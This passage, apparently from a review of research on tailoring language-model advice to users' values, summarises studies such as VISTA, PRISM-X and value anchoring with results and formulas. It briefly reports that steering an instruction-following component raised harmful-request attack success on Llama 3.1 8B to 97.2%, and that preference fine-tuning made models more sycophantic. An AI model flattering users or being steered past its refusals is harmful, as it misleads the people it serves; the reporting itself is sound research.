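The main results depend on a model's ratings of the values expressed in text, so Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared those ratings with people's. Fifty-one participants each read ten responses, half untailored and half written under the selected-values prompt, and rated how much each response emphasised six values. The prompt raised the average rating for the targeted values by only 0.19 on the six-point scale, to 4.62, and left ratings of the other values unchanged. The model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.48, which is respectable for a task on which people often disagree.

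A rise of 0.19 can reorder values that were close together, so it doesn't contradict the increase in rank correlation, but it suggests that a reader would see only a slight difference. The untailored responses already scored 4.44 for the same values, which left little room for a rise. Participants didn't rate the values in the adapters' responses, so the highest figure, 0.522, rests only on the model's ratings. Participants also didn't say whether the advice suited them, because Poole and Jahanbakhsh wanted to measure consistency with a profile, not how much people liked the result.

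### Naming one value changes the others

*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) helps explain how a prompt with two priorities can represent a profile of 19 values. Its method, *value anchoring*, adds one line to the questionnaire's instructions, telling the model to answer as a person that is, for example, "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution". Six models answered all 57 items in one go, 300 times for each type of prompt.

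The models gave the named value the highest score. Naming one value also affected how they scored the rest. They scored its neighbours on Schwartz's circle highly and the values opposite it lowest, with a roughly smooth fall and rise in between.

Rozen and colleagues then compared the correlations between values in the models' answers with those among 53,472 people. Their measure of misfit is 0 when the two patterns match. For Gemini Pro at its least random setting, misfit was 0.11 with value anchoring, 0.42 with a demographic prompt and 0.87 with no persona. But on GPT-4, personas the model wrote itself did about as well as value anchoring, and in one setting Gemma 2 27B fitted slightly better with a demographic prompt.

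This spreading effect is useful when a person's values follow the usual pattern. It causes errors for other people, because the model assumes that any value the prompt omits follows that pattern. Someone who ranks both achievement and caring near the top is unusual, so a prompt that names only achievement would probably make the model underestimate how much this person cares about family. It is unclear whether this happens to the same degree in written advice, because Rozen and colleagues studied only questionnaire answers given in character.

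Naming more values does not fully solve the problem. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) prompted ten models with several values at once, each at a stated strength from "strongly rejects" to "strongly values". Two similar values combined roughly as their stated strengths implied, but when two values were opposed, models tended to express one at the expense of the other. With five values, the one marked strongest dominated, and instructions to reject a value mostly weakened its expression instead of reversing it. The responses therefore lose some of the gradation in the prompted profile.

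### Priorities that go against the model's habits

The match also depends on what the user cares about. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that for people whose top value was protecting nature, the match rose from 0.24 with untailored advice to 0.61 with selected values and adapters. It rose from −0.04 to 0.41 for people whose top value was dominance, or power over others, and from 0.11 to 0.43 for those whose top value was achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these differences come from the model's default leaning, which is cautious and considerate of others.

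They describe these self-enhancement values as the hardest to steer. That is true of the final scores, but people who put dominance first gained more (0.45) than people who put nature first (0.37). They ended lower mainly because the untailored model's responses matched their values so poorly. The choice of method also matters more for them. The full-profile prompt raised their match only to 0.04, so a user who had answered all 57 questions would have got advice almost unrelated to the answers. Achievement-first users started low and also gained less.

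Models also differ in how much they resist. Kim and colleagues found that Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved little, especially away from benevolence and universalism, while Grok 4, Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved a long way in both directions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is of little use now. Low steerability is not always a fault. In one exchange, the prompt described a person who strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them and asked whether this person would give money to charity, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to play the part.

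Scores in a value profile are relative to each user's own average, so a low score does not mean that the user rejects that value. Someone can rank caring below achievement and still care a great deal about their family. A model that treats "lower priority" as "rejects" would caricature an ambitious user, but if it avoided acknowledging the lower priority at all, it would keep giving that user advice meant for someone else.

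### Prompted values and the model's own

Models also express values without being asked. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, investigated whether value prompts use the same internal mechanisms as this unprompted expression. They had models, mainly small ones, answer real users' questions with and without a value instruction. For each value, they averaged the model's internal activations over responses that expressed it and subtracted the average over responses that did not. This gave two directions in the activations for every value, one "intrinsic" and one "prompted".

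The two directions partly overlapped. Adding the intrinsic direction to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B raised the model's questionnaire score for the target value by an average of 1.74 points on the six-point scale, and adding the prompted direction raised it by 2.21. When Han and colleagues removed what the two directions shared, the intrinsic remainder added only 0.47 points, while the prompted remainder still added 1.62.

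Much of that remainder has little to do with any particular value. The difference between the prompted and intrinsic directions was similar for all ten values Han and colleagues studied, and it appears to represent a general readiness to follow instructions. In a test with harmful requests, adding this common component to Llama 3.1 8B raised the rate of successful attacks from 13.3% to 97.2%. The result suggests that a value prompt works partly by making the model more obedient, but it does not show that an ordinary value prompt makes a model unsafe, because the researchers amplified the component artificially.

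The prompted direction also narrowed the model's vocabulary. When Han and colleagues used it to steer the model towards achievement, frequent words included "achievement", "growth" and "goals". When they used the intrinsic direction, frequent words were more like "work" and "project". A user who values achievement presumably wants advice about the work, not repeated praise of achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh told their models not to name the values, which guards against the most obvious form of this repetition.

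### Ten turns later

Most of these experiments judged a single reply, but people often discuss hard decisions at length. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) ran ten-turn conversations between an assistant model and another model that played the user. The ten scenarios set self-direction against security or universalism against power. By default, the three assistant models leaned towards self-direction and universalism. Liscio and colleagues pushed the assistant, the user or both towards one side. At each turn, they used a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, to estimate which value the assistant was expressing more.

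When a stored profile is right, the instruction and the user favour the same value. Even then, the model often returned to its own leaning when that value was security or power. In one set of conversations, both the system prompt and the user argued for power. Llama 3.1 8B moved towards power for three or four turns, then reversed, and by the seventh turn it favoured universalism again. The text stayed fluent, so a user would have had no obvious sign of the change. Reminders, which a judge model triggered when it detected drift, kept the model favouring power, but for security they worked no better than the system prompt alone.

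Activation steering reverted less but sometimes made the text incoherent. When Liscio and colleagues used it to push Qwen3-14B towards security, and the user also pushed towards security, the model began to repeat itself and its coherence score fell from 83.5 to 25.0 out of 100.

An assistant with an outdated profile would have instructions that conflict with what the user now wants. When the instruction and the user pulled in opposite directions, the side that matched the model's own leaning won 39 of 48 comparisons, whether that was the instruction or the user. So neither the profile nor the user's present wishes reliably determined the outcome. However, the users were simulated, and Liscio and colleagues did not check the probe against human judgment.

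Poole and Jahanbakhsh select values afresh for every request, which would at least renew the instruction at each turn, but they tested only single replies. *DIAL* (2026), a study of steering towards general concepts, also reports that an instruction given once at the start weakens over ten turns, and that steering the activations at every token preserves the concept better.

### What a known profile leaves undecided

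The strongest personalisation, selected values with adapters, also scored lower on logic. The model judge gave it 3.41, compared with 3.995 for untailored advice. Human raters saw a smaller drop, from 4.10 to 3.88, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh think the model judge partly penalised values that differed from its own. Some evidence supports this, as the judge gave lower marks to advice that favoured personal goals even when only the prompt had changed.

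Some of the loss looks real, though. In an example Poole and Jahanbakhsh print in full, a user is offered a six-month funded residency to make a series about street vendors. The user also coordinates medication deliveries for three elderly neighbours and helps a sister with newborn twins. The user's profile ranks achievement, self-direction and wealth high. The untailored model recommended staying, but every version given the user's values recommended going.

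The recommendation fits the profile, but the reasons are weaker. The user had said that finding cover would be "a scramble" and that some real harm could slip through. The response to the selected-values prompt said that arrangements seemed to be in place, which treated the difficulty as solved instead of weighing it. The full-profile response apparently mistook Schwartz's value "face", which means public image, for face-to-face relationships. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and a stronger one would probably avoid the second mistake. The first is harder to rule out, because an instruction to favour one side could lead any model to play down the facts on the other.

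The user also ranked dependability, being someone others can rely on, moderately high, but the prompt had room for only two values and didn't include it. With room for a third, the model would still have had to decide how much a moderate priority should count against two strong ones when the neighbours' medication is at stake, because a questionnaire about life in general doesn't measure that.

The models could not postpone the decision either, because they were instructed to give a clear recommendation in two to four sentences and not to call the options equally good. The experiment therefore shows how well advice can follow a profile, but not when a balanced answer would have served the user better. It also did not test asking first whether anyone else could deliver the medicine, as a friend who knew this user's values well might do.

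## PRISM-X: learning from a person's choices compared with describing the person

Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured how closely advice matched a value profile, but did not ask people whether the advice suited them. They also needed a long questionnaire. A model can instead learn about a person from which of several responses they prefer, which takes that person less effort. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of learning with using a written description of the person, and had that person judge the results.

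### The same people, two years apart

The preferences came from an earlier project, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which in late 2023 recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants gave their demographics, wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave, and described their values in their own words. They then held six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something people around them disagree on.

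Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a hidden score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two responses to rate at each turn. This produced 68,371 ratings, each linked to the rater's profile. The models were told to stay within 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings. All participants spoke English, and the sample over-represented white, Western and educated people.

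Participants agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers were important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed widely about whether a model should reflect their values, and the average score for this was 54. Their survey ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a response. A description of a person, even in their own words, may therefore differ from what their choices suggest.

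In September 2025, 530 of these people, from 52 countries, came back for PRISM-X. They were shown the instructions they had written two years before, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences.

### Four models for each person

Each participant compared four models:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B with no further training.
- The pooled model was the same model fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings together.
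- The individual model was fine-tuned on the same ratings, but also learned a set of weights for each person.
- The prompted model had no further training and received a description of the participant.

The individual model represents a person as ten "soft tokens", strings of numbers that go in front of the request as if they were words. They are a weighted mixture of components that all users share, so the model can learn about one person partly from the ratings of others. (VISTA also represents a user numerically, but works from survey answers.) For each pair of responses, the training compares how much more likely the preferred response y₁ has become, relative to the original model π₀, with the change for the other response y₂:

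m(u) = β log [π(y₁ | x, u) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x, u) / π₀(y₂ | x)]

Here x is the request, u the user, and β a constant that controls how far the model may move from the original. The training minimises

loss = −α log σ(m(u)) − (1 − α) log σ(m(u₀))

where σ turns the margin m into a probability between 0 and 1, and u₀ is a generic user. The first term rewards the model for matching this person's choice when it knows who is asking, and the second for matching it when it doesn't. The constant α sets the balance between the two. The pooled model's training has only one such term, with no user in it.

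The prompted model had four versions, and each participant was randomly assigned one. The versions used Llama with either 8 or 70 billion parameters, and their prompts contained either demographics alone or demographics plus a profile that GPT-4o wrote from the person's stated preferences, past conversations and ratings. The two versions with profiles therefore also drew on the person's choices, but the model received what GPT-4o had learned from them as a written description.

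Participants went through four rounds without knowing which model was which. Three rounds repeated the kinds of conversation from 2023, and one was about emotional wellbeing. In each round they wrote one message, saw all four models' responses and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated each from 0 to 100.

### How much of the gain was individual

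The table gives the results, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last two columns compare each model with the base model.

| Model | Favourite first response | Odds of ranking first | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 22.0% | 1 | 0 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.60 (1.42 to 1.82) | +4.33 (3.00 to 5.65) |
| Individual | 31.8% | 1.70 (1.51 to 1.92) | +5.78 (4.47 to 7.10) |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 (0.70 to 0.93) | −3.61 (−4.93 to −2.30) |

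Learning from choices clearly helped, but about three quarters of the gain in ratings came from learning what people in general like. Fitting the model to the individual added only 1.46 points on a 100-point scale. That difference was statistically significant in the ratings but not in the rankings. Kirk and colleagues estimated from the rankings that the individual model would beat the pooled model in 51% of comparisons (49% to 53%).

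Even the 1.46 points may not all be due to the individual weights, because the two models were also trained differently. A stricter test would give people the individual model with somebody else's weights, but none of the four models was set up that way. The pooled model may also have been slightly personalised already. If people returned to the subjects they had discussed in 2023, it could have learned what people who raise those subjects tend to like.

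Participants could not reliably tell which models were personalised, and their judgments of how personalised each model felt mostly followed their preferences. After one response, their favourite model was also the one that felt most personal in 79.4% of rounds. The pooled model, which had no information about them, felt personal almost as often as the individual one. The difference was significant only in the ratings, at 1.45 points, and not in the first choice or the rankings. The prompted model had information about them but felt less personal than the base model.

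The prompted model did poorly in large part because its responses were short. Its first responses averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 355 for the fine-tuned ones, and every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being the favourite by 1.57. Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the prompted model no longer did significantly worse in first choices or rankings. The individual model kept a significant advantage over the base model, while the pooled model lost more of its advantage. The 70-billion-parameter version of the prompted model was the favourite first response less often than the smaller version. Kirk and colleagues note that they did not optimise their prompts and that prompting probably works better on the strongest models.

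### What people were rewarding

PRISM-X measured how much participants liked the responses, not whether the responses reflected their values. Participants rated the models "according to your preferences" even in conversations about something that mattered to them, and the fine-tuned models' advantage was no different in those conversations than in others.

Some of what people liked has little to do with values. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the responses from 1 to 10 on several traits. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy by 0.50 points, attempts to build a relationship with the user by 0.63, and specificity by 0.46. With length held constant, each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.88 points higher, and each extra point of sycophancy with one 2.25 points higher. The increase in sycophancy alone would correspond to about 1.1 rating points, not much less than the whole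 gain from the individual weights. This estimate is rough because it relies on correlations. But an assistant that learns from ratings may learn to flatter its user as well as to help, and the ratings can't be used to tell the two apart.

Participants were nevertheless fairly comfortable with this way of learning. On a 0 to 100 scale of acceptability, they gave methods that use people's ratings or stated instructions an average of 74.2, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer things from demographics, chat histories, psychological traits or physical reactions.

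### Real and simulated judges

Researchers often test personalisation on simulated users, which are much cheaper than real ones. Kirk and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the person's demographics, instructions and description of their values. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the four conversations the real person had held. In the other, it held its own conversations and ranked those.

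| Judge | Picked the person's favourite model |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| GPT-4o holding its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o reading the real conversations | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings, compared with their ranking | 68.8% |

The last row shows that people were not fully consistent either, but they agreed with themselves far more often than GPT-4o agreed with them. Across all participants, the models' overall simulated scores correlated with the human ones at 0.98 or more. As with simulated voters, this accuracy about the population hid many errors about individuals. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, it even ranked the pooled model ahead of the individual one, an order that a test of personalisation needs to get right.

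The simulated users had other faults that a researcher could miss by checking only the averages. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the model shown first as best 44.9% of the time and the one shown last 7.2% of the time, although the order was random. They preferred general policy debates such as universal basic income, while real people also raised abortion, immigration and the war between Israel and the Palestinians. They also flattered the models far more than people did. GPT-4o is an old model and the prompting was simple, so a newer model or a better prompt may simulate users more accurately, but a high correlation between averages would not be enough to show this.

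### One choice, two personas

The individual model's weights are ten strings of numbers that nobody can interpret well enough to correct a mistake. A written persona inferred from the same choices would be easier to check, but a single choice usually has several explanations. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks what to eat and prefers the answer "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak". This person may want a vegetarian option, or may just like the enthusiasm.

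The same happens with values. Suppose the user with the job offer sees two responses. Response A recommends taking the job because the higher salary would let the user save a year's living costs. Response B recommends staying because the move would strain the relationship. The user picks A. This choice fits a persona who dreads running out of money and wants a reserve, but it also fits one who wants enough savings to leave employment and work independently. The first persona values security most and the second self-direction, which are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. If the user later asks whether to give up a permanent post for freelance work, the model should urge caution if the first persona is right and encourage the user if the second is.

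If both kinds of people would pick A equally often, the choice does not help to tell them apart. A choice between advice to go freelance and advice to keep the permanent post would be much more informative. Suppose 80% of the independent people and 20% of the security-minded ones would prefer the freelance advice. If the two personas were equally likely beforehand, a user who prefers that advice is independent with a probability of 4/5. (Response A may also simply have been the more cheerful one, and the Deep Value Benchmark tests whether models mistake such a liking for a value.)

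### From a persona to a tailored response

Balepur and colleagues split the work into *persona inference*, which explains a choice, and *persona tailoring*, which writes for the persona. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a request and two responses, one of which people preferred.
2. Ask a large model to describe, in a sentence, someone who would prefer the chosen response. The description should give broad traits or needs without repeating the response.
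3. Ask the same about the rejected response, since some people would have good reasons to prefer it.
4. Add the persona for the chosen response to the training example.
5. Train a smaller model to write the chosen response, and not the rejected one, when it sees the request with that persona.

To check the personas, they gave GPT-4o each persona with both responses and asked which one that person would prefer. With personas from Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o picked the intended response 91% of the time. This shows that a persona could explain a choice, not that it is the correct explanation. Both personas in the job example would pass this check, because each predicts response A. The training data didn't record who had made each choice, so they couldn't compare a persona with the real person.

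The second half of the method worked better. Balepur and colleagues compared their tailored model with one trained on the same choices without personas, and gave both models a persona with the request. A judge model rated the tailored model's response as more personalised in 45.8% of comparisons and less personalised in 26.7%, with the rest tied. The advantage was larger for personas inferred from rejected responses, and these personas describe less common needs. Ordinary training on majority choices apparently makes a model worse at serving people outside the majority, even when they say what they want.

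Eight students then wrote 144 personas of their own and rated the responses. On one of two sets of questions, the tailored model's responses were significantly more personalised and answered the questions equally well. The improvement on the other set was small. The students wrote down their needs, so this part of the study supports tailoring to a stated persona, not inferring one. Most of the needs were closer to tastes than to values. In one dataset, the words most typical of the inferred personas included "meticulous" for chosen responses and "to-the-point" for rejected ones. The tailored model also tended to treat any persona as harmless and relevant, and some personas led it to give inaccurate or biased answers.

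### A persona from several choices

A model that has several choices from one person can test its explanations of them. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) first have a model guess which response the user preferred in each pair, and why. They discard the reasoning behind wrong guesses. They repeat this with ten random subsets of the user's choices and keep the set of explanations that best predicts the user's other choices. The model then writes a persona from those explanations. Finally, they repeat the search with the persona provided, to find the most useful past choices to include as examples.

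In the job example, an explanation based on security would fit the user's first choice but not their preference for the freelance advice. The method can correct such an explanation only if the user has judged a pair for which the two explanations predict different choices. Most users had judged few pairs, with a median of 22 for those from PRISM and 7 for those from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models.

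The test was to predict which of two new responses a user would prefer. Ryan and colleagues kept only difficult pairs, on which several models disagreed. The table gives the percentage of pairs that Llama 3.3 70B predicted correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

| What the model had | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 54.4 | 56.7 |
| Demographics | 53.9 | Not available |
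| Written persona | 53.8 | 53.7 |
| Selected past choices | 57.8 | 62.0 |
| Persona and past choices | 57.0 | 62.0 |
| Fine-tuning on pooled choices | 63.5 | 71.5 |
| Pooled fine-tuning, persona and past choices | 63.4 | 72.2 |

The margins of error are 1 to 2 points for PRISM and 4 to 5 for Chatbot Arena. On this model, the written persona added nothing by itself, and all of the gain came from the examples. The persona was more useful to a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy on PRISM rose from 52.8% to 55.0% with a persona written using improved instructions. As in PRISM-X, the largest gain came from pooled choices, and adding information about the individual made no clear further difference.

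The personas contained some real information about users. PRISM participants had said what they wanted from a model, so Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each persona strongly matched those wishes. Personas written by the 70-billion-parameter model matched the right user 56.1% of the time and a random user 46% to 47% of the time. Since nearly half matched a stranger, most must be rather generic. The most common themes among the Chatbot Arena personas were analytical depth and structured information, while only eight personas centred on social or environmental concerns. Ryan and colleagues point out that a choice alone does not show whether the user responded to an answer's content or its style.

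Predicting which response a person will choose is also different from writing one they will like. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that a personal reward model's accuracy at predicting choices between pairs of responses is a very poor guide to how well it can steer a model's writing. The SynthesizeMe results show only that past choices help a model judge finished responses.

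### Does the persona need to be written out?

Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025), in *WikiPersonas*, reached a more favourable conclusion about written personas. They chose 50 famous people who differ on subjects such as politics and diet. GPT-4 wrote questions for each person and judged which answers that person would prefer. Half the questions were specific to the person, and half were ones the famous people would want answered differently. Tang and colleagues then gave a small model, Zephyr 7B, different kinds of information: a few past questions with preferred answers, a persona inferred from such examples, a learned numerical representation, or the person's name.

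Putting this information in the prompt of an unmodified model changed little. Fine-tuning a separate copy for each person worked well for that person, but on the divisive questions it did not transfer to anyone else. The best practical method was to fine-tune one shared model on data from many people, with each person's persona placed before their questions, so that the model could also serve people who were not in its training data. With this method, personas inferred by GPT-4 worked better than raw examples. The numerical representation did well on personal questions and poorly on divisive ones, perhaps because it encoded liking and disliking something in much the same way.

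The benefit depended on training the model to use a persona. When GPT-4 judged written responses, the shared model with personas beat the same model without them in 68% of comparisons. The unmodified model did worse with a persona, winning 45% of comparisons against itself without one. This may help to explain why personas did so little in SynthesizeMe's prompts and in PRISM-X, where the models had no such training. A written persona also has the practical advantage that any model can read it. For this reason, *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses text to connect two separate steps, inferring preferences and writing the response.

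WikiPersonas comes closer to studying values than the other studies of choices, since disagreements about politics or diet often reflect values. But its evidence about people's preferences is indirect. GPT-4 judged the answers instead of the 50 people themselves, and human annotators agreed with its judgments 78% of the time. GPT-4 also wrote the most successful inferred personas, so part of their advantage may come from GPT-4 judging consistently with its own view of each person. Tang and colleagues argue against this, saying the improvement must come from better personas because the shared model had no shortcut for predicting preferences. When they left a whole subject out of the training and tested the model on it, the people chosen for their differences on politics and family were among those it served worst.

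## VISTA: estimating values from a few survey answers

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) estimates a person's values from survey answers, adjusts a language model to fit the estimate, and chooses which further questions to ask. Because the estimate is numerical, it can represent several possible explanations of the person's choices, and the system can work out which question would best distinguish between them. A written persona gives a model only one explanation and usually leaves out how uncertain it is.

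### A hidden estimate of the user

VISTA builds on variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. Ordinary training on human preferences fits one scoring function r for everybody. Poddar and colleagues added a hidden, or latent, variable z that differs between users. In their version of the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for choices between two options, the probability that a user prefers response A to response B is

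P(A over B | z) = exp r(A, z) / [exp r(A, z) + exp r(B, z)]

Suppose A advises a user to go freelance and B advises keeping a permanent job. If A scores one point higher than B for an independent user, the predicted chance that the user chooses A is 73%. If B scores one point higher for a security-minded user, that chance is 27%. Without z, and with equal numbers of both kinds of user, a single function does best by scoring A and B equally, which predicts a 50% chance for everyone.

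Nobody can observe z directly, so a network called the encoder estimates it from the user's recorded answers D. The result is a bell curve instead of a single point:

q(z | D) = N(μ, σ²)

This is the posterior, the estimate after seeing the evidence. It has a mean μ and a variance σ² for each dimension of z, and a large variance means that the answers leave that dimension uncertain. Unlike Schwartz's 19 values, VISTA's 32 dimensions have no names.

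VISTA's encoder turns the text of each statement the person chose into numbers, weights the statements and combines them into μ and σ². A second network, the choice model, scores possible answers given z. Because its input includes the text of each answer, it can also score answers to questions outside its training data. For the main predictions, VISTA adjusts μ in 100 small steps to fit the person's answers better, with a penalty for moving far from the encoder's estimate.

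Poddar and colleagues tested their version on simulated users who each judged responses by a single criterion. When half the users judged by helpfulness and half by honesty, and the test kept only pairs on which the two groups disagreed, a small model with the hidden variable predicted 75% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for a single scoring function.

### When the encoder ignores the user

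Training maximises

average log P(the user's choice | z) − β · KL(q(z | D) ‖ p(z))

The first part rewards correct predictions. The second is a penalty for moving the encoder's estimate away from p(z), the estimate for a user who has answered nothing. KL measures how far apart the two estimates are, and the constant β scales the penalty. The penalty discourages the encoder from inferring too much from a few answers. But it is also zero if the encoder returns p(z) for every user. The choice model can then use only the responses, so it predicts what people in general prefer.

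In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that variational preference learning often fails in this way, which is known as *posterior collapse*. With four types of simulated user, it collapsed on both models and at every value of β they tried. Its accuracy was about 57%, the same as a single scoring function's, and rose to about 62% when they prevented the collapse. Accuracy doesn't always reveal the problem. With two types of user, the smaller model scored 62.0% in a collapsed run and 62.4% at a setting where the encoder still told users apart.

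Part of their remedy is to pair each real user with an imaginary mirror user who made the opposite choice every time. Training pushes the encoder to give the mirror user the opposite mean, −μ, and a similar variance. An encoder that returns the same estimate for everyone cannot give the two users opposite means. VISTA also uses mirror users.

### From the estimate to the model's answers

This is the first step that involves the language model. A third network, called a hypernetwork because its output modifies another network, turns the mean μ into a vector. VISTA adds this vector to the internal activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, at its tenth layer. The language model's weights don't change. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also steered activations, but with a fixed vector for each named value, whereas VISTA computes one for each user. Each request takes the same amount of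 compute however many questions the user has answered. For free text, the hypernetwork produces 16 soft tokens instead, like those in PRISM-X.

The vector has the same length for every user and only its direction varies, so it affects the response as strongly when a user's values are still very uncertain as when those values are clear. VISTA uses the variance σ² to choose questions, but not to decide how much to rely on the estimate when answering. Xu and colleagues leave that to future work. An assistant would need to take this uncertainty into account to judge when a balanced answer is safer than a tailored one.

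### How much of the gain was about the person

Xu and colleagues used three datasets:

- Food2D has simulated users who differ in how much they like spicy and vegetarian food. They choose with some randomness, so even a perfect model of their tastes would score only 66%.
- The World Values Survey data come from 5,652 respondents in the United States and the United Kingdom, with each item rewritten as a choice between statements such as "religion is important in my life" and its opposite. Each of the 848 people in the test had about 130 answers for VISTA to learn from.
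- PrimeX has 858 Americans. VISTA saw their answers to 18 questions about the world in general, such as whether it is safe, and predicted their opinions on medicine, science and risk. The encoder had trained only on the World Values Survey, so this also tested whether it works on a new questionnaire.

The main comparison was with the same language model given the person's answers in its prompt. Two controls measure how much of VISTA's accuracy depends on knowing the person. One replaces the person's estimated values with those of an average person, and the other replaces them with another respondent's. The prompted model had only the second control. The table gives the percentage of held-out answers that each method predicted correctly. Contested items are those on which no more than about 70% of people took the same side.

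| Data | Method | Own profile | Average person | Another person's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | VISTA | 64.9 | 63.3 | 62.6 |
| | Answers in prompt | 62.3 | Not tested | 60.4 |
| World Values Survey, contested items | VISTA | 55.5 | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| | Answers in prompt | 55.2 | Not tested | 50.6 |
| PrimeX | VISTA | 63.3 | 60.9 | 58.0 |
| | Answers in prompt | 62.9 | Not tested | 60.2 |
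| Food2D | VISTA | 61.4 | 50.4 | 49.4 |
| | Answers in prompt | 51.9 | Not tested | 49.4 |

VISTA beat the prompted model by 2.61 points on the World Values Survey, but most of that lead had little to do with the individual. VISTA was more accurate with an average person's profile than the prompted model was with the person's own answers. Its hypernetwork had trained on thousands of other respondents, so it had learned how people in these two countries usually answer. On contested items, where that knowledge helps least, the lead fell to 0.32 points. On those items, using the right person's profile instead of someone else's improved the prompted model's score by 4.6 points and VISTA's by 3.6.

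VISTA and the prompt roughly tied on PrimeX, with VISTA 0.41 points ahead. Xu and colleagues note that using the user's own profile instead of another person's improved VISTA's score by twice as much as the prompt's. But another person's profile also lowered VISTA's score more, and VISTA's gain over the average person was 2.4 points. On Food2D, VISTA's lead of nearly ten points reflects knowledge of the user, since it scored close to chance without that knowledge. Food2D's users are the simplest of the three groups, with only two tastes to learn.

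On the World Values Survey, VISTA's choice model predicted 78.9% of the held-out answers correctly without any language model. When the same estimate was used to steer Llama, accuracy was 64.9%, below even the 72.7% that the choice model reached for an average person. Using the right person's estimate raised accuracy by 8.7 points in the choice model but only 2.3 points in the steered model. VISTA had therefore inferred far more about people than the steered model's answers reflected. One possible reason is that a single vector had to adjust the model's answers to 226 different items. The loss was small or absent on the other two datasets.

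Steering improved predictions most for people with unusual views, but the model still got most of their unusual answers wrong. When a person's answer differed from the most common one, VISTA predicted it correctly 41% of the time on the World Values Survey and 24% on PrimeX. On PrimeX, this was 11.2 points better than with the average profile, but accuracy was 3.7 points lower on answers where the person agreed with the majority.

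Xu and colleagues also had the steered model write opinions on the PrimeX topics, and a judge model identified which side each text took. VISTA's texts matched the person's view 2.7 to 4.3 points more often than the prompted versions' texts did. The gain over VISTA's average-person control was only 1.2 points, so here too most of the advantage came from general training. VISTA's texts did read more naturally. When the prompt contained a persona, 78% of texts included the person's beliefs about the world, even when the topic was pensions, compared with 0.9% of VISTA's texts.

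### Choosing the next question

Few people would answer 130 questions before asking for advice. VISTA therefore looks for the question whose answer would tell it most about the answers it still has to predict. If T is an answer it wants to predict and Y the answer to a possible question, the expected information is

I(Y; T) = H(T) − average of H(T | Y) over the possible answers

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, it is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain.

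Suppose the assistant is trying to predict whether a user would leave a permanent post for freelance work, and both answers are equally likely, so H(T) is 1. It can ask one of two questions, and it has data from other people on how the answers are usually related.

| Question | "Yes" among people who would stay | "Yes" among people who would leave | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a steady income matter more to you than choosing your own work? | 80% | 20% | 0.28 bits |
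| Do you save part of your income every month? | 90% | 70% | 0.05 bits |

Either answer to the first question makes one outcome 80% likely, leaving 0.72 bits of entropy. The second question is less informative because most people in both groups say yes. A "yes" raises the chance of staying only from 50% to 56%. A "no" would lower it to 25%, but only one person in five gives that answer. The second question leaves 0.95 bits on average, so the assistant should ask the first, about the steady income.

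VISTA stops asking questions when the best remaining one is worth less than a set fraction of what the best first question was worth for that user. In the example, the savings question is worth only 0.03 bits once the user has answered the income question. If the fraction is a fifth, the threshold is 0.056 bits, so the assistant stops.

On the World Values Survey, VISTA stopped after an average of 8.1 of the 131 questions and achieved 94% of the gain in accuracy that a person's full set of answers would have given. One question gave 44% of that gain and two gave 70%. Standard computerised adaptive testing, which many exams use to adjust questions to the candidate, achieved 42% with its best stopping threshold.

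That comparison somewhat favours VISTA, because the standard method places everyone on a single scale. This suits a test of ability in one subject, but not a survey that covers religion, immigration and trust in science. The percentages also make the difference look larger than it was. VISTA's accuracy was 1.65 percentage points higher than the standard method's best result. If that is about half of the full gain, the full gain is only a little over 3 points.

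The results on the other datasets were less striking. On PrimeX, VISTA stopped after a quarter of the questions with 62.5% of the gain, while the standard method asked nearly all of the ten questions allowed and did about as well. On Food2D, the standard method stopped sooner, after 10 comparisons to VISTA's 14.7, and each method kept about 95% of its own full gain.

The system stops when the remaining questions would add little, which can happen before it knows the user well. If neither question in the freelance example had been informative, the assistant would have had no reason to continue, even though the chance of leaving was still 50%.

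### Inferring unasked values from stated ones

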